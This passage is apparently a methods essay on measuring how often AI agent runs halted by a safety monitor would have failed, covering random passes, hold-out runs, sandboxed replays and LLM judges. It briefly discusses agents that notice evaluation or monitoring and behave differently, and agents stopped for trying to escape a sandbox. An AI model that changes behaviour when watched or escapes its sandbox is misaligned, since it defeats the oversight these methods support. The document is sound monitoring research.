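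On 200 synthetic datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and accurate. Balachandar and colleagues then modelled breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or younger, about half of whom had been tested, and fixed the overall cancer rate at 2%. Among untested women who returned for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Without the prevalence constraint, the model wrongly estimated that risk falls again at the upper end of this age range.

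For an agent, the prevalence could come from unmonitored tests before deployment. Suppose the operator of the walk knows that 30% of runs fail when left alone and that 3/7 raise an alarm. The alarmed runs must then fail 70% of the time if left alone. Since the alarmed runs that the reviewer passed fail only 55% of the time, the ones the reviewer stopped would have failed 74% of the time. The difference between these two rates shows the effect of the reviewer's hidden information. But this method can't estimate the overall failure rate, because it takes that rate as an input, and a rate measured on last month's agent may not apply to this month's.

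The expertise constraint is also harder to justify. A project's programming language might influence the reviewer only through its effect on the agent's risk, but not if reviewers are warier of languages they don't know. Doctors tend to test the patients most at risk, whereas a monitor intervenes in the riskiest runs and so hides their outcomes. The data are therefore thinnest where the committor is highest, and the estimates there depend more on the model's assumptions.

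### Comparing runs instead of labelling them

Reviewers may find it easier to say which of two runs was in more danger than to put a probability on either. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, trained a severity score on such comparisons. Training requires the score to be higher for the more severe state and penalizes abrupt changes over time.

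They first simulated a flu in which either a rising temperature or a rising white blood cell count could lead to death. A logistic regression trained on deaths had an AUROC of 0.974 when nobody received treatment. In another simulation, doctors often treated high temperatures in the training data but only high cell counts in the test data. The regression had learned that high temperatures were fairly harmless, and its AUROC fell to 0.510, barely better than chance. The two scores trained on comparisons reached 0.978 and 0.996. However, the comparisons came from a rule that was correct by construction, which human reviewers cannot match.

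The scores ordered the stages of sepsis better than three widely used scoring systems on the records of 16,234 intensive-care patients. The training and test comparisons came from the same clinical guideline, so this result partly measures agreement with that guideline.

Agent reviewers could compare pairs of paused transcripts in the same way. Their answers would help rank runs that ended at different alarms, which may not be possible from the recorded steps alone. But comparisons give only an order, so the operator still needs some passed runs, correctly weighted, to turn the ranking into probabilities. In the walk, for example, a committor of 0.7 at state 7 fits the comparisons as well as one of 0.3. The operator would also have to drop the penalty for abrupt changes, because sepsis develops over hours but an agent can delete a database with one command.

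## Letting a random share of flagged runs continue

Weighting and imputation both use runs that got past the monitor for reasons the operator didn't choose and may not know. In *randomized non-intervention*, the operator lets a set share of flagged runs, chosen at random, continue and logs how they end. The operator then knows each flagged run's probability of continuing exactly, and the runs that continue differ from the stopped ones only by chance.

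With a pass probability of 0.1, about 43 of the walk's 429 flagged runs continue. About 30 of them fail and 13 finish safely, which gives a committor of 0.7 at the alarm, a value that could not be estimated from the truncated log. Letting these runs continue raises the monitored system's failure rate from 0 to 0.03.

### How to run the trial

1. Decide in advance which flagged runs are eligible. An excluded run has a pass probability of 0, and the result will not apply to runs like it.
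2. When an alarm fires, save the state and the score, then make the draw before anyone looks at the run.
3. If the run passes, let it continue as though no alarm had fired, without a warning to the agent or a person standing by to step in.
4. Log any later alarms in that run, but don't act on them.
5. Record how the run ended, and wait long enough for slow failures to come to light.
6. Stop after a number of passes fixed in advance, or earlier if a failure is worse than the plan allowed for.

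The draw comes before any human review because a reviewer who can veto a pass will veto the runs that look worst, which brings back the hidden-information bias described in the previous section. If someone must have a veto, they should use it before the draw, and the vetoed runs count as ineligible.

Retries can also make the recorded probability wrong. If a scheduler restarts a stopped task and each attempt gets its own draw at 0.1, a task with three attempts passes with probability 0.27. Using one draw for all attempts at a task prevents this. Agents that share files or accounts also need the same draw, since a run that is allowed to continue can delete a shared folder and make the others fail.

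The stopping rule also affects the estimate. An operator who ended the trial at the first failure would, on average, report a failure rate of 0.83 instead of the true 0.70, because the last run counted would always be a failure. Ending the trial at the 59th failure reduces this bias to less than 0.01.

### One draw per run or one per alarm

Step 4 uses one random draw for the whole run. Drawing again at every alarm would let the monitor stop the run later, which seems safer, but it would also make the weights larger. If the chance of continuing is 10% at each alarm, a run with two alarms continues past both with probability 0.01 and has a weight of 100.

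Suppose the monitor in the walk re-arms when a run drops below 7. Without intervention, 64% of failures would come after a second alarm. If a single random draw decides whether a run may continue past all its alarms, 1,000 runs produce about 30 recorded failures. If there is a new draw at each alarm, they produce about 11, and on average fewer than one comes from a run that alarmed twice. The estimated start value from a log with no such failure is about 0.11, the one-pass risk, instead of 0.30.

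The operator can still recover the committor if a run's prospects are the same at a second alarm as at the first. Of the passed runs that end before another alarm, 70% fail, so an unweighted count of these runs gives the committor. This count needs about 2.6 times as many runs as one draw per run to reach the same precision, with about the same number of failures. But a real agent's prospects may have changed by the second alarm, because it may be stuck in a loop or have found a way around the obstacle that caused the first. One draw per run doesn't require the prospects to be the same.

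### Lower pass probabilities for higher scores

Payment companies face the same problem when they block suspected fraud, because nobody learns whether the cardholder would have disputed a blocked payment. Manapat describes Stripe's solution in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In the simplest version, Stripe lets through a random 5% of the payments that its fraud model would have blocked, and counts each one 20 times in evaluation and training.

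Manapat's worked example has a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe lets a random 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 fraudulent payments among the 100,000. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe couldn't calculate this figure if it blocked every high-scoring payment. Manapat also leaves a gap of about 60 days before training, because cardholders can take weeks to notice fraud. Harm from a password leaked by an agent could take as long to become visible.

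In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, he warns of a subtler bias. If a model blocks some types of fraud more reliably than others, the next model learns mainly from the types that got through.

Manapat prefers a pass probability that falls as the score rises. It is uncertain whether payments near the threshold are fraudulent, but a payment with the maximum score almost certainly is, so he would let through perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 payments with that score. He imagines a risk team that is willing to let through $10,000 of fraud a month and wants most of it to come from payments near the threshold.

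An agent operator has too few alarms to use these rates. If each flagged run had a one in 1,000 chance of continuing, a log with 429 flagged runs would contain no continued runs about two times in three, and a single continued run would have a weight of 1,000. Setting a minimum probability of continuing reduces both problems. With a minimum of 2%, for example, no weight exceeds 50.

How steeply the pass probability should fall as the committor q rises depends on what the operator wants to know. If the operator wants the overall failure rate of flagged runs, and every failure does equal harm, the estimate is most precise for a given number of failures when the pass probability is proportional to √(1 − q). This is because the outcome of a pass has variance q(1 − q) and a pass causes q failures on average, and the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the ratio of variance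 to expected failures. A run with a committor of 0.5 should pass about twice as often as one at 0.9, and about seven times as often as one at 0.99.

The two kinds of flagged run from the previous section, which fail with probability 0.5 and 0.9, show the size of the effect. Assume that the score can now tell them apart and that the operator estimates each failure rate separately before averaging them:

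| Pass probability at 0.5 | Pass probability at 0.9 | Passes | Failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 6.9% | 48 | 30 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 10% | 43 | 30 | 0.063 |
| 23.3% | 2.6% | 56 | 30 | 0.073 |

The steep schedule in the last row does worse than equal probabilities because the estimate for the more serious runs is based on five or six passes. A steep schedule makes sense for deciding whether to move the threshold, which is the decision Manapat has in mind, or when the highest-scoring runs would also do the most harm.

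### What a given precision costs

If flagged runs fail with probability c, a standard error of s takes c(1 − c)/s² passes, and a share c of those fail. For the alarm at 7:

| Standard error | Passes | Expected failures | Flagged runs needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21 | 15 | 210 |
| 0.07 | 43 | 30 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 59 | 840 |
| 0.025 | 336 | 235 | 3,360 |

The pass probability changes only how long the trial takes. Getting 84 passes takes about 2,000 runs of the walk at a pass probability of 10% and about 400 at 50%, with 59 expected failures either way. A slower trial gives the operator more chances to stop it, but the agent is also more likely to be updated before it ends.

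Checking an alarm that fires at a lower committor leads to fewer failures. If flagged runs fail with probability 0.1, roughly the level at which ProbGuard stopped its household agent, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.02 requires letting 225 flagged runs continue, of which about 23 will fail. The other 200 or so will finish harmlessly, and the monitor would have stopped them unnecessarily.

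### How many runs to hold out

Whether 59 failures are worth accepting depends on how many later runs will rely on the result. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out this trade-off for medical risk scores. A *hold-out set* is a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so that their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. If N patients are affected in total and n are held out, the total cost is

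ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost per held-out patient, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n held-out cases. A larger hold-out set leaves more patients without a score but gives everyone else a better one. The hold-out set is the best size when holding out one more patient would add as much cost as the improved score would save.

If the score's mean squared error falls as 1/n, the best hold-out size grows as √N, so a population 100 times as large needs a hold-out set ten times as large, and the share held out falls to a tenth. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, if updates become more frequent as the population grows, the total harm from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). It grows at least in proportion to N if the score is never updated or if later versions are trained on patients whose care it has already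 influenced. The proof assumes that the true risk drifts gradually and that a more accurate score always leads to better care.

Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best set size was 10,271, or about 2.6%, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. They used synthetic data because they lacked the original patient data. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with data, gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases differed by only about 0.1%. That number changes little near its minimum and rises faster when the set is too small than when it is too large, so they advise erring towards a larger set.

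The counterpart for an agent is to switch the monitor off from the start in a random share of runs. In the walk, holding out 100 of 1,000 runs leads to as many failures as letting a tenth of the flagged runs continue. Either way, 43 runs continue from state 7 and 30 of them fail. But choosing at random among flagged runs gives a more precise estimate of the start value, because the other runs still show how often the agent reaches the alarm. The standard error is 0.032, against 0.046 from the 100 held-out runs alone. Choosing at the alarm also lets the operator exclude a run that is about to do something terrible. Holding out runs from the start is better if the agent can tell whether a monitor is watching and behaves differently when it is.

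The square root also appears in the theory of *apple tasting*, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. A learner classifies cases one at a time and sees the true label only when it predicts 1, which in monitoring means letting the run continue. Stopping a harmless run also counts as a mistake, as *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) makes explicit, but the learner gets no feedback from it.

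In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied how mistakes accumulate over T cases when one of the learner's rules is always right. Depending on the set of rules, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √T or grows as T. The √T growth is due to missing feedback, since it never occurs when the learner sees every label. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the problem to a learner that chooses the order of the cases, as an operator could with a queue of paused sessions. These results count all mistakes equally, so they don't reflect that deleting a database is worse than interrupting a task.

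### Who bears the failures

An operator who lets a flagged run continue expects it to fail. In the walk, seven in ten such runs fail. The harm falls on whoever owns the files or the account, and they may never have agreed to take part. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the medical version of this problem under the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, which all apply to agents as well. The customers whose tasks raise the most alarms would bear most of the failures, even if the improved monitor benefits everyone.

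Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it is often less ethical to go without a hold-out set than to use one. A hold-out set limits the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives expose the whole population to inaccurate scores.

The earlier example of an alarm misplaced at state 5 illustrates their reply with numbers. Letting 84 of the runs stopped there continue would cause about 42 failures and show that the committor is near 0.5, not the estimated 0.7. The operator could then move the alarm back to 7, where it still catches every failure but lets 171 more runs in every 1,000 finish safely. Even if a failure is nine times as bad as a safe finish is good, the trial's benefit outweighs its harm after about 2,000 runs. But this calculation treats one user's completed tasks as making up for another's lost data.

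The reply is weaker for flagged agents than for patients. A woman in the pre-eclampsia hold-out set would still receive ordinary care, and only about one in 40 women in these studies developed the condition. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also justify hold-out sets mainly by the lack of a viable alternative, whereas an agent's operator can sometimes continue a stopped run in a copy of its environment, as the next section describes. They accept that if nobody may go without a score, the only option is a score that performs worse. They find hold-out sets easier to defend for mild outcomes such as tooth decay. By the same reasoning, random passes are much easier to defend for an agent that typically fails by formatting a report badly than for one that can send payments.

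### Ways to reduce the harm

The operator can restrict the trial to tasks with reversible effects. Suppose 60% of flagged runs qualify, and 60% of those fail when allowed to continue. The failure rate over all flagged runs could then be anywhere from 36% to 76%, because the excluded 40% might all finish safely or all fail. The excluded runs may well be more dangerous. If 85% of them would fail, the overall rate is 70%, and an operator who applied the measured 60% to every alarm would set the threshold too high for tasks where failures do permanent damage.

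Another option is to replace the agent's real credentials with credentials for test accounts when the alarm goes off. The run continues, and the operator sees what the agent tries to do. But the trial can't measure how real customers, colleagues or security systems would have responded, including whether one of them would have prevented the failure. The agent may also notice the change and behave differently.

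A later stopping point preserves the real environment. In the walk, the operator could let passed runs continue from 7 but stop any that reach 9. Of 84 passed runs, about 19 would reach 0 and 65 would be stopped at 9, so none would fail. This shows that q(7) = 7/9 × q(9), so the committor at the alarm is at most 0.78, but q(9) remains unknown.

The operator can then make a second draw at state 9. Letting about 22 runs continue from there would lead to 20 failures. If the factor of 7/9 is already known precisely from enough harmless runs, the estimate of q(7) then has a standard error of about 0.05. A single draw at 7 took 59 failures to reach the same precision. Most of the uncertainty about a run at 7 is whether it will reach 9, and the operator can find that out without letting any run fail.

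The saving depends on reliably stopping runs at state 9. With the two-step delay from an earlier example, half of the runs that reach state 9 would fail before the halt took effect. With a real agent, the monitor also has to recognise the equivalent of state 9, and the agent may go from a suspicious plan to a deleted database in one command.

### A stopping test on recorded robot runs

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs when its alarms prevent outcomes from being observed. The monitor watches robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After every episode, it refits its last layer using whether the robot succeeded, so stopping an episode early would leave it without that training label.

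In an appendix, they simulated such stops on five sets of simulated tasks. As in the procedure above, there was one draw per run. At its first alarm, an episode continued with probability 0.5, and otherwise the refitted layer received no outcome from it. Compared with a monitor that received every outcome, the within-task AUROC changed by between −0.019 and +0.002, depending on the task set, when the continued episodes had a weight of 2. Without weights, it changed by between −0.004 and +0.006.

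The differences are too small to interpret individually. Jadhav and colleagues ran each check with a single random seed, and they report that single-seed values can differ from their three-seed averages by up to about 0.03.

The design suggests several possible reasons why so little was lost. Half of the flagged episodes kept their outcomes, so the monitor always had examples of what happens after an alarm. It also started from a version trained on complete episodes, and the refitting pulls it back towards that version when there are few new outcomes.

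AUROC may also fail to show the bias, because it measures only how well the committor ranks episodes. Suppose 40% of episodes fail, and the alarm flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, which is roughly what the monitor did. Dropping half of the flagged episodes lowers the failure rate in the training data from 40% to 28%. A committor fitted to those data without weights would be too low, but it could still rank the episodes correctly. Jadhav and colleagues also withheld outcomes only from the refitted layer. The rule that adjusts the alarm threshold still received every successful episode.

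Finally, the episodes were recordings, so no alarm ever stopped a robot. Jadhav and colleagues did not try the stopping test on their recordings of real robot arms, where outcomes were much scarcer. When they randomly removed half of those outcomes, the AUROC fell by 0.060, compared with at most 0.022 in simulation.

In simulation, false labels hurt performance more than missing ones. Flipping a fifth of the outcomes lowered the AUROC on all five task sets, by up to 0.038. This supports leaving a stopped run unlabelled rather than guessing how it would have ended, at least when a random half of the flagged runs still run to the end.

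### A coin at every tool call

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomized the interventions. One of their agents handles customer orders in τ-bench Retail, a simulated online shop. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software freezes the proposal and chooses with equal probability whether to run it directly or have a stronger model review it first. The reviewer may approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The run continues either way, so its outcome is always observed.

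From these runs they estimate three effects on final success:

- The effect of reviewing one call while later calls still get a coin toss.
- The effect of reviewing one call if nobody reviews any later call.
- The gain from a policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing.

Estimating the first effect requires few assumptions, because the probability is exactly one half at every toss. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviewing a call raised the success rate on average, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The effect was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but uncertain for changing payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing calls that read data made almost no difference on average, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

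A second benchmark, ToolSandbox, simulates a phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and recommend separate trials to confirm promising targets.

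These are estimates of the intervention gain, which Zhang and colleagues could measure only by replaying runs. Neither these estimates nor the failure rate of the unreviewed calls is a committor. After an unreviewed call, each later call still has an even chance of review, so that failure rate describes an agent with a monitor that is on half the time.

Suppose that in the walk, the monitor re-arms below 7 and each alarm has a 50% chance of stopping the run. Of the runs that continue past their first alarm, 37% later fail, compared with a committor of 70% at that point and a one-pass risk of 25%.

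Very few runs in the data have no reviews. A run with ten tool calls has a 1/1,024 chance of never being reviewed, so if all 2,280 retail runs were that long, about two would have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a fitted model for the second and third effects. To estimate how often the agent would succeed without reviews, they start from the average success rate and subtract the estimated effect of every review that took place. In the model, a review's effect depends on a few hand-picked features, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call returned an error. The confidence intervals are valid only if this model is correct.

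In the retail test, Sawarni and colleagues used the model to estimate the gain from nine review policies for GPT-5 nano, then ran each policy directly in 456 new episodes. Both estimates of the gain were positive for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the model's interval. An operator who wants to estimate the committor without the model can make one random draw at the start of each run to decide whether that run goes entirely without review.

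## Labelling stopped runs by continuing them in a copy

Random passes measure the committor at the alarm, but the resulting failures are real. If the operator can copy a stopped run along with its files, programs and accounts, the copy can continue and fail without harming anyone. The operator can then use the copy's ending as a *counterfactual label* for the stopped run, meaning an outcome assigned by simulating or judging how the run would have ended.

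### Saving and continuing a run

1. When the alarm fires, save the full state, as listed earlier, along with the memory of running programs.
2. Restore it in an isolated copy, with test credentials and simulated versions of outside services.
3. Replay recorded actions in the copy and check that every result matches the original.
4. From the saved state, let the agent continue several times with fresh randomness until each continuation reaches A or B. The monitor may keep scoring but must not act.
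5. Label the state with the share of continuations that failed.

A program that was running at the alarm holds information in memory, so the memory must be saved as well as the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox (a closed environment in which an agent runs its commands) that saves files and memory together and stores only what has changed since the last save. On software-repair tasks, saving took about 11 milliseconds, which fitted into the time the agent spent waiting for its language model. Restoring took about 2 milliseconds, and up to 64 continuations could start from one saved state.

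*TenonAgent* (2026) describes a simpler method that rebuilds the sandbox from its saved files. This works only between actions, and only if no later action needs a background program, an open connection or anything else left in memory. Otherwise the original sandbox has to stay in place.

Neither method can undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox, such as writing to a remote database. The copy also needs to be cut off from real services. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that language-model agents produce different tool calls after a restore, which can get past the usual checks for duplicates, so a copy with access to a real payment service might pay a bill twice. DeltaBox runs its continuations inside one virtual machine, where they share an operating-system kernel and some files, so an agent stopped for trying to escape its sandbox should have a separate machine for each continuation.

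The same variability complicates the replay check. The agent would choose new actions in the copy, so the operator has to feed the recorded actions to the copy and compare the results. A stopped run has no recorded actions after the alarm, so the replay should start from an earlier save and finish at the alarm.

### How many continuations, and which label

In the walk, continuing each of the 429 stopped runs once gives the equivalent of 1,000 complete runs, so the estimated start value has a standard error of 0.014. This takes about 9,000 extra steps, compared with 12,000 in the monitored log. Continuing each stopped run 16 times would take about 144,000 steps and lower the standard error only to 0.011.

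When estimating an average over many flagged runs, continuing more runs is therefore better than continuing each run more often. In the mixed population from earlier sections, half the flagged runs fail with probability 0.5 and half with 0.9. With a budget of 400 continuations, continuing 400 runs once each gives a standard error of 0.023 for the average committor, while continuing 25 runs 16 times each gives 0.045.

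Running several continuations per state is useful when the operator needs that state's committor, for instance to decide whether a specific alarm was justified. If the committor is 0.7, the share of continuations that fail has a standard error of 0.23 with four continuations and 0.11 with sixteen.

Researchers who train language models on mathematics also label unfinished solutions by continuing them. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and its training labels often come from sampling several continuations from that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines a soft label as the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label as 1 if at least one does.

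If failure means a wrong answer, the soft label estimates one minus the committor, but the hard label doesn't. With eight continuations from state 7 in the walk, at least one would finish safely 94% of the time, so training on hard labels would give a committor estimate of 0.06 there. With sixteen continuations the estimate would be 0.003, so adding continuations makes the error worse.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless argues against soft labels, because eight continuations give a noisy estimate and because a correct step may get a label below 1, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish correct steps from mistakes. The second reason matters for finding the step where a solution went wrong, but a committor should assign 0.7 to a step from which 70% of runs fail, even if the step is correct.

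A soft label also omits how many continuations produced it. Three failures in four and twelve in sixteen both give 0.75, but the standard error is 0.22 with four continuations and 0.11 with sixteen. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the counts instead. For each step, the model predicts a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success probabilities. Training favours curves that make the observed number of successes likely.

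Their data had 16 continuations per step. When the models chose the best of 16 answers, the new method was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary soft labels, depending on the underlying model. But the selection rule also penalised answers with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were more accurate.

### Robot runs restarted from saved states

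Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used continuations to test monitors for robot arms. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs by two vision-language-action models, of which 262 failed, all by running out of time. They then started 128,340 continuations from states saved along these runs. In some the robot carried on as before, while others began with a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and pulled back before the model resumed control.

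They checked the restored states by replaying 3,000 of them with the same random seeds, and the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. They also ran a stricter test with the random disturbances switched off, but found that in tasks with simulated sensor noise, the robot received different observations in the continued run than in the original. They corrected the error and repeated the affected continuations.

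Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran four continuations from each saved state, or sixteen from each state near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable. They used a cautious estimate of the success probability so that a few lucky continuations wouldn't make a state count as recoverable. For k successes in K continuations, the estimate was the 25th percentile of the distribution Beta(k + ½, K − k + ½). They called a state recoverable if this estimate was at least 0.5, which requires at least three successes in four continuations or ten in sixteen.

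In a recheck of 20 failed runs with 32 continuations per state, the classification changed for fewer than 2% of the states. The cautious estimate would still be a poor training label for a committor because it overstates the probability of failure. With four continuations from state 7 in the walk, it would average 0.79 instead of 0.70.

In the main test of one robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had any saved state from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. The last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. With the scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34, so many of the failing runs had a high committor but were still worth interrupting. The recovery didn't always help. For the other robot model, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either action, and for weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT the script did worse than carrying on.

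These probabilities depend on two choices that an operator labelling stopped runs also has to make. One is the time allowed. The continuations had only the time left in the original run. When the second robot model got a fresh time allowance instead, 29 of its 55 failed runs changed between recoverable and unrecoverable. (This comparison predates the sensor-noise correction.)

The other choice is the source of randomness. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues added small random errors, whose size they chose, to the arm's movements. Without these errors, none of the 61 failed runs they could replay exactly had a successful continuation under OpenVLA-OFT alone. A language-model agent's own sampling usually provides the randomness, but the operator should keep the settings used in deployment.

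They also calculated whether stopping and restarting a run would be worthwhile. In their main tests, a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful run. Even a detector that recognised every failing run immediately would lose more than it saved if it also stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A monitor based on how long the arm had gone without moving stopped 7% of successful runs. All the failures were harmless timeouts in a simulator, so this limit doesn't apply to an agent that might delete a database.

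### What Waymo simulated after its drivers took over

Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, applied the idea to public roads. Most of its test cars carried a trained operator who could take over, and after a takeover no one could observe what the car would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, took the takeovers from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, and simulated the next few seconds without them.

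Waymo gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment before the takeover and let it continue driving in simulation. The company used the version that had been running in the car, because newer versions had benefited from what it learned from those takeovers. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, Waymo replaced that path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

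In simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact, but 27 led to one. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, some as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Five of the eight most severe, in which an airbag opened or would have opened, were simulated. Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

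For each takeover, the model of the other road user produced a single fixed response, so the label was 0 or 1. If the continuations were random, such labels would average to the committor over many runs. With one fixed response they don't, because a state with a small chance of collision is labelled 0 every time.

The figures show roughly how much this could matter. If the 27 takeovers that ended in contact in simulation were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If each of the others had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in contact, perhaps because the other driver was looking at a phone, that would add at least 27 contacts, as many as the simulation found. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality and that some simulations without contact might have been real collisions. They suggest assigning probabilities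 in future.

### When the copy behaves differently

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) stresses the need to understand how people would have reacted to the car. Waymo only had to predict a few seconds of braking and swerving, but a stopped agent may have had hours of work left, during which users might have answered its questions and colleagues might have noticed its mistakes.

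*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 human users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information up front and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could bias a committor estimate in either direction, because the agent is less likely to make a mistake when the user explains the request clearly, but more mistakes go through when the user rarely objects.

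The choice of simulator also affects the label. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate changed by nearly nine percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user. An operator can repeat the continuations with several simulated users to see how much the label changes, although all of these users might be too cooperative.

The agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, and continuing from a real transcript makes that suspicion less likely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took the beginnings of real conversations and had a model write the next response. On each of three measures, the rate at which the model showed signs of suspecting an evaluation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. In traditional alignment tests, such signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times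 as common as in real use.

A long continuation gives the agent more chances to notice that the services around it are fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reconstructed a security incident with simulated internet services. Most of the models tested considered, in most samples, whether services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The investigation warns that this could lead to an overestimate of misbehaviour in deployment, presumably because an agent that thinks nothing is real has less reason to be careful. An agent that thinks it is being assessed might be more careful.

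*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A copied run keeps its original task, so the operator mainly has to make the environment convincing. One way to do this is to run the agent inside the real software that normally connects it to its tools, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does in its tests.

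Some stopped runs can't be restored, and these may be the more dangerous ones, because an agent that has changed remote systems is harder to copy and more able to do damage. If so, the share of copies that fail will underestimate the share of all stopped runs that would have failed. A random trial restricted to reversible tasks has the same bias.

### Asking a judge

A person or a language model can instead read the transcript of a stopped run and decide whether it would have failed. This takes much less work than continuing the run and doesn't require a restorable state. But a judge can't predict chance events. All the runs stopped at state 7 in the walk are alike and most would fail, so a judge forced to choose would sensibly label them all failures, giving a failure rate of 100% instead of 70%.

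Judged labels are informative only if flagged runs differ in ways a judge can see. Suppose they do, and 300 of the 429 would still have failed. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 (it correctly labels 80% of the runs that would have failed) and a specificity of 0.9 (it correctly labels 90% of those that would have finished safely). It then labels 240 of the 300 failures correctly and mistakes 13 of the 129 safe runs for failures, so it labels 253 runs, or 59%, as failures.

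If c is the true failure rate, the judged rate is 0.8c + 0.1(1 − c), or 0.1 + 0.7c. Solving for c gives

c = (0.59 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.70.

In general, the operator subtracts the false positive rate (one minus the specificity) from the judged rate, then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the walk, the correction raises the estimated start value from 0.25 to the correct 0.30.

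The correction gives a rate for the whole group, but retraining requires a label for each run. Of the 253 runs judged failures, 240 (95%) would have failed. Of the 176 judged safe, 60 (34%) would have failed. The operator can therefore use 0.95 and 0.34 as soft labels instead of 1 and 0.

The judge's error rates must come from flagged runs whose endings are known, which random passes supply. The judge should read each of these runs only up to the alarm, as it does with a stopped run. Judging complete transcripts of ordinary runs is much easier, because most look harmless and the ending is visible. Measured that way, sensitivity might be 0.95 and specificity 0.99, and the correction would turn 59% into 62%.

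A weak judge makes the correction unstable. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the judged rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a value of 0.09 when Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology questions, and 0.38 when it graded another's. Correcting one model's scores with the judge's error rates on the other model's answers could even reverse which model appeared better. An operator who updates the agent should therefore measure the judge's error rates again.

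*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few true ones

If an operator has some true outcomes, it may be better to estimate the committor directly from them than to use them only to measure the judge's error rates. Letting 43 flagged runs continue, of which 30 fail, estimates the committor at the alarm with a standard error of 0.070. Using the same 43 runs to estimate the judge's error rates, then correcting its verdicts on the other 386, gives a standard error of 0.089.

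Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for seven language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. On a benchmark where people choose the better of two answers, none of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, though a judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

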